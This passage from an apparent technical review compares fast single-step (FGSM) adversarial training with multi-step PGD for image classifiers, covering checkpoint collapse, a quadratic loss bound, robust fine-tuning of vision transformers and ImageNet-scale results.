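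FGSM-RS may have had a similar problem in one of its three runs. Two runs near 46% and one near 37% would give its average and spread, and 37% is about what plain FGSM achieves after this kind of rescue.

Checkpoint selection can also pick a network that has already collapsed. In one of Pan's runs, the chosen checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine similarity between its FGSM and PGD directions was 0.055, so Pan suggests multiplying the validation score by this similarity during selection.

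That would not have caught another collapsed run, in which the similarity stayed at 0.85 and validation accuracy at 59.2% until the end of training. Accuracy on test images was 25.6%. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution. However, validation used ten steps of PGD and testing used 50, so the weaker validation attack may explain much of the gap.

The benchmark's own results for ELLE on CIFAR-10 show the same warning sign. Accuracy averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD, with a spread of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 25.3. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would fit the AutoAttack figures. If so, the third run still scored well under the PGD attack used to select its checkpoint. Publishing every run's AutoAttack accuracy, for both the selected and the final weights, would make such cases easy to spot.

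### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee left the attack alone and changed the loss that the network trains on. Let Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change that an attack causes in the logits, p the probabilities for the clean image, and e_y the label vector, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature in any direction is at most 1/2. A second-order Taylor expansion therefore gives

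L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + (p − e_y)·Δ + ¼‖Δ‖²

The right-hand side is the network's training objective. The first term is the loss on the clean image, the second is the first-order change in loss, and the third penalizes any change in the logits, even one that does no immediate harm.

For example, a model might assign a clean image probabilities of 0.90 for the true class and 0.09 and 0.01 for the other two. If an attack lowers the true class's logit by 1 and raises the second class's logit by 1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.57. The bound is 0.11 + 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.80.

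The bound covers only the perturbations that the attack finds, so it can't guarantee robustness when FGSM stops working. Its value therefore has to come from smoothing the loss. You and Lee measured lower curvature around 1,000 test images after training with it.

They also tried a version that gradually returns to the ordinary loss, which usually preserved more clean accuracy. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained on the bound throughout:

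| Training method | AutoAttack, ordinary loss | AutoAttack, bound | Hours, ordinary loss | Hours, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.3% | 38.5% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.2% | 47.0% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.8% | 47.3% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.3% | 49.9% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

The bound improved PGD training almost as much as it improved N-FGSM, so it barely narrowed the gap between them. It made FGSM-RS worse, which You and Lee attribute to smoothing the loss around poor attacks. They don't report the spread between runs, and their two figures for N-FGSM with the ordinary loss differ by more than the gains of about two points.

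### Fine-tuning models that are already robust

FGSM is much more stable when training starts from a robust network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started from two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches), Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They adapted the models to five tasks: Caltech256 (everyday objects), dog breeds, flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

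They compared plain FGSM with seven-step PGD and found no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. The limit depended on how much of the network they allowed to change. On Caltech256 with Swin-B, these were the largest budgets at which FGSM remained stable:

| Trainable part of the network | Largest stable budget |
|---|---|
| All weights | 8/255 |
| Small added layers (adapters) and the classifier | 12/255 |
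| Bias terms and the classifier | 16/255 |
| Final classification layer only | 32/255, the largest tested |

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights stops the network from distorting its features. This fits the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017, since a network with frozen features can do little to reshape its loss around each image. Random starts and GradAlign did not help overall at 8/255, and GradAlign took 51% longer than plain FGSM.

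FGSM fine-tuning took about a quarter as long as PGD fine-tuning, averaging 192 minutes instead of 776 for Swin-B on Caltech256. Across the five tasks, using FGSM instead of PGD lowered Swin-B's accuracy under ten-step PGD by an average of 0.39 percentage points at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, while its clean accuracy rose slightly. ViT-B/16 lost 1.85 points at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, average losses on the dog and flower tasks were at most 0.5 points, but the tests used only 1,000 images per task, too few to measure differences that small.

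Freezing the features does not make FGSM a stronger attack. At 16/255, a network with only its final layer trained by FGSM was 3.8 points less robust than one trained by PGD, and at 32/255 the gap was 5.9 points, even though neither collapsed.

Zhao and Bagchi report the highest test robustness reached in any epoch, which can hide a later decline and makes both methods look slightly better than they would in use. The reported savings also exclude the original adversarial training on ImageNet. Still, their results are good evidence that plain FGSM is enough for someone who can download a robust model and needs a perturbation budget of 8/255 or less.

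### ImageNet and large models

Adversarial training is harder to get working on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) notes that runs can fail completely, and recommends starting from a network already trained on clean images. Strong ImageNet models have mostly been trained with multi-step attacks. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), for example, a Swin-B trained with five-step PGD reached 38.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, then the best result.

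The most direct comparison at this scale comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. To save computation, they split training into a long first stage on small images and a short second stage on full-size ones. They then varied the number of attack steps in each stage for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and tested the results with 20 steps of PGD:

| Attack steps, first stage | Attack steps, second stage | Clean | PGD |
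|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

The network in the first row, trained only on single-step attacks, did not collapse. Its robust accuracy was 1.9 points lower than in the third row, and its clean accuracy was two points higher. Using three steps in the first stage doubled that stage's computation and added no robustness. Most of the benefit of a multi-step attack can therefore come from a short period at the end of training.

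Wang and colleagues' largest model has a billion weights and trained on a web collection of more than a billion images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, beating the previous record by 11.4 points. Although the model was built to reduce the compute needed for robust training, the released version used multi-step attacks throughout, with two steps in the first stage and three in the second, according to their code repository.

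Transformers may be less prone to collapse than convolutional networks. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a small transformer on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.9% with plain FGSM training and 22.2% with two-step PGD training. But on PathMNIST, the same kind of network trained with FGSM classified 82.4% of FGSM images correctly and only 8.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.1% after two-step PGD training.

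None of these studies tests single-step training of a billion-weight model from start to finish, or of a large transformer from scratch on ImageNet at 6/255 or 8/255. The ViT-B/16 result is for 4/255, a budget at which FGSM had not collapsed on a ResNet-50 either. The newest remedies are also untested at this scale. The largest dataset in the FastAT Benchmark is Tiny-ImageNet, and Teymourian and colleagues, who lacked the computing resources for full ImageNet, ran SORA once on 100 of its classes.
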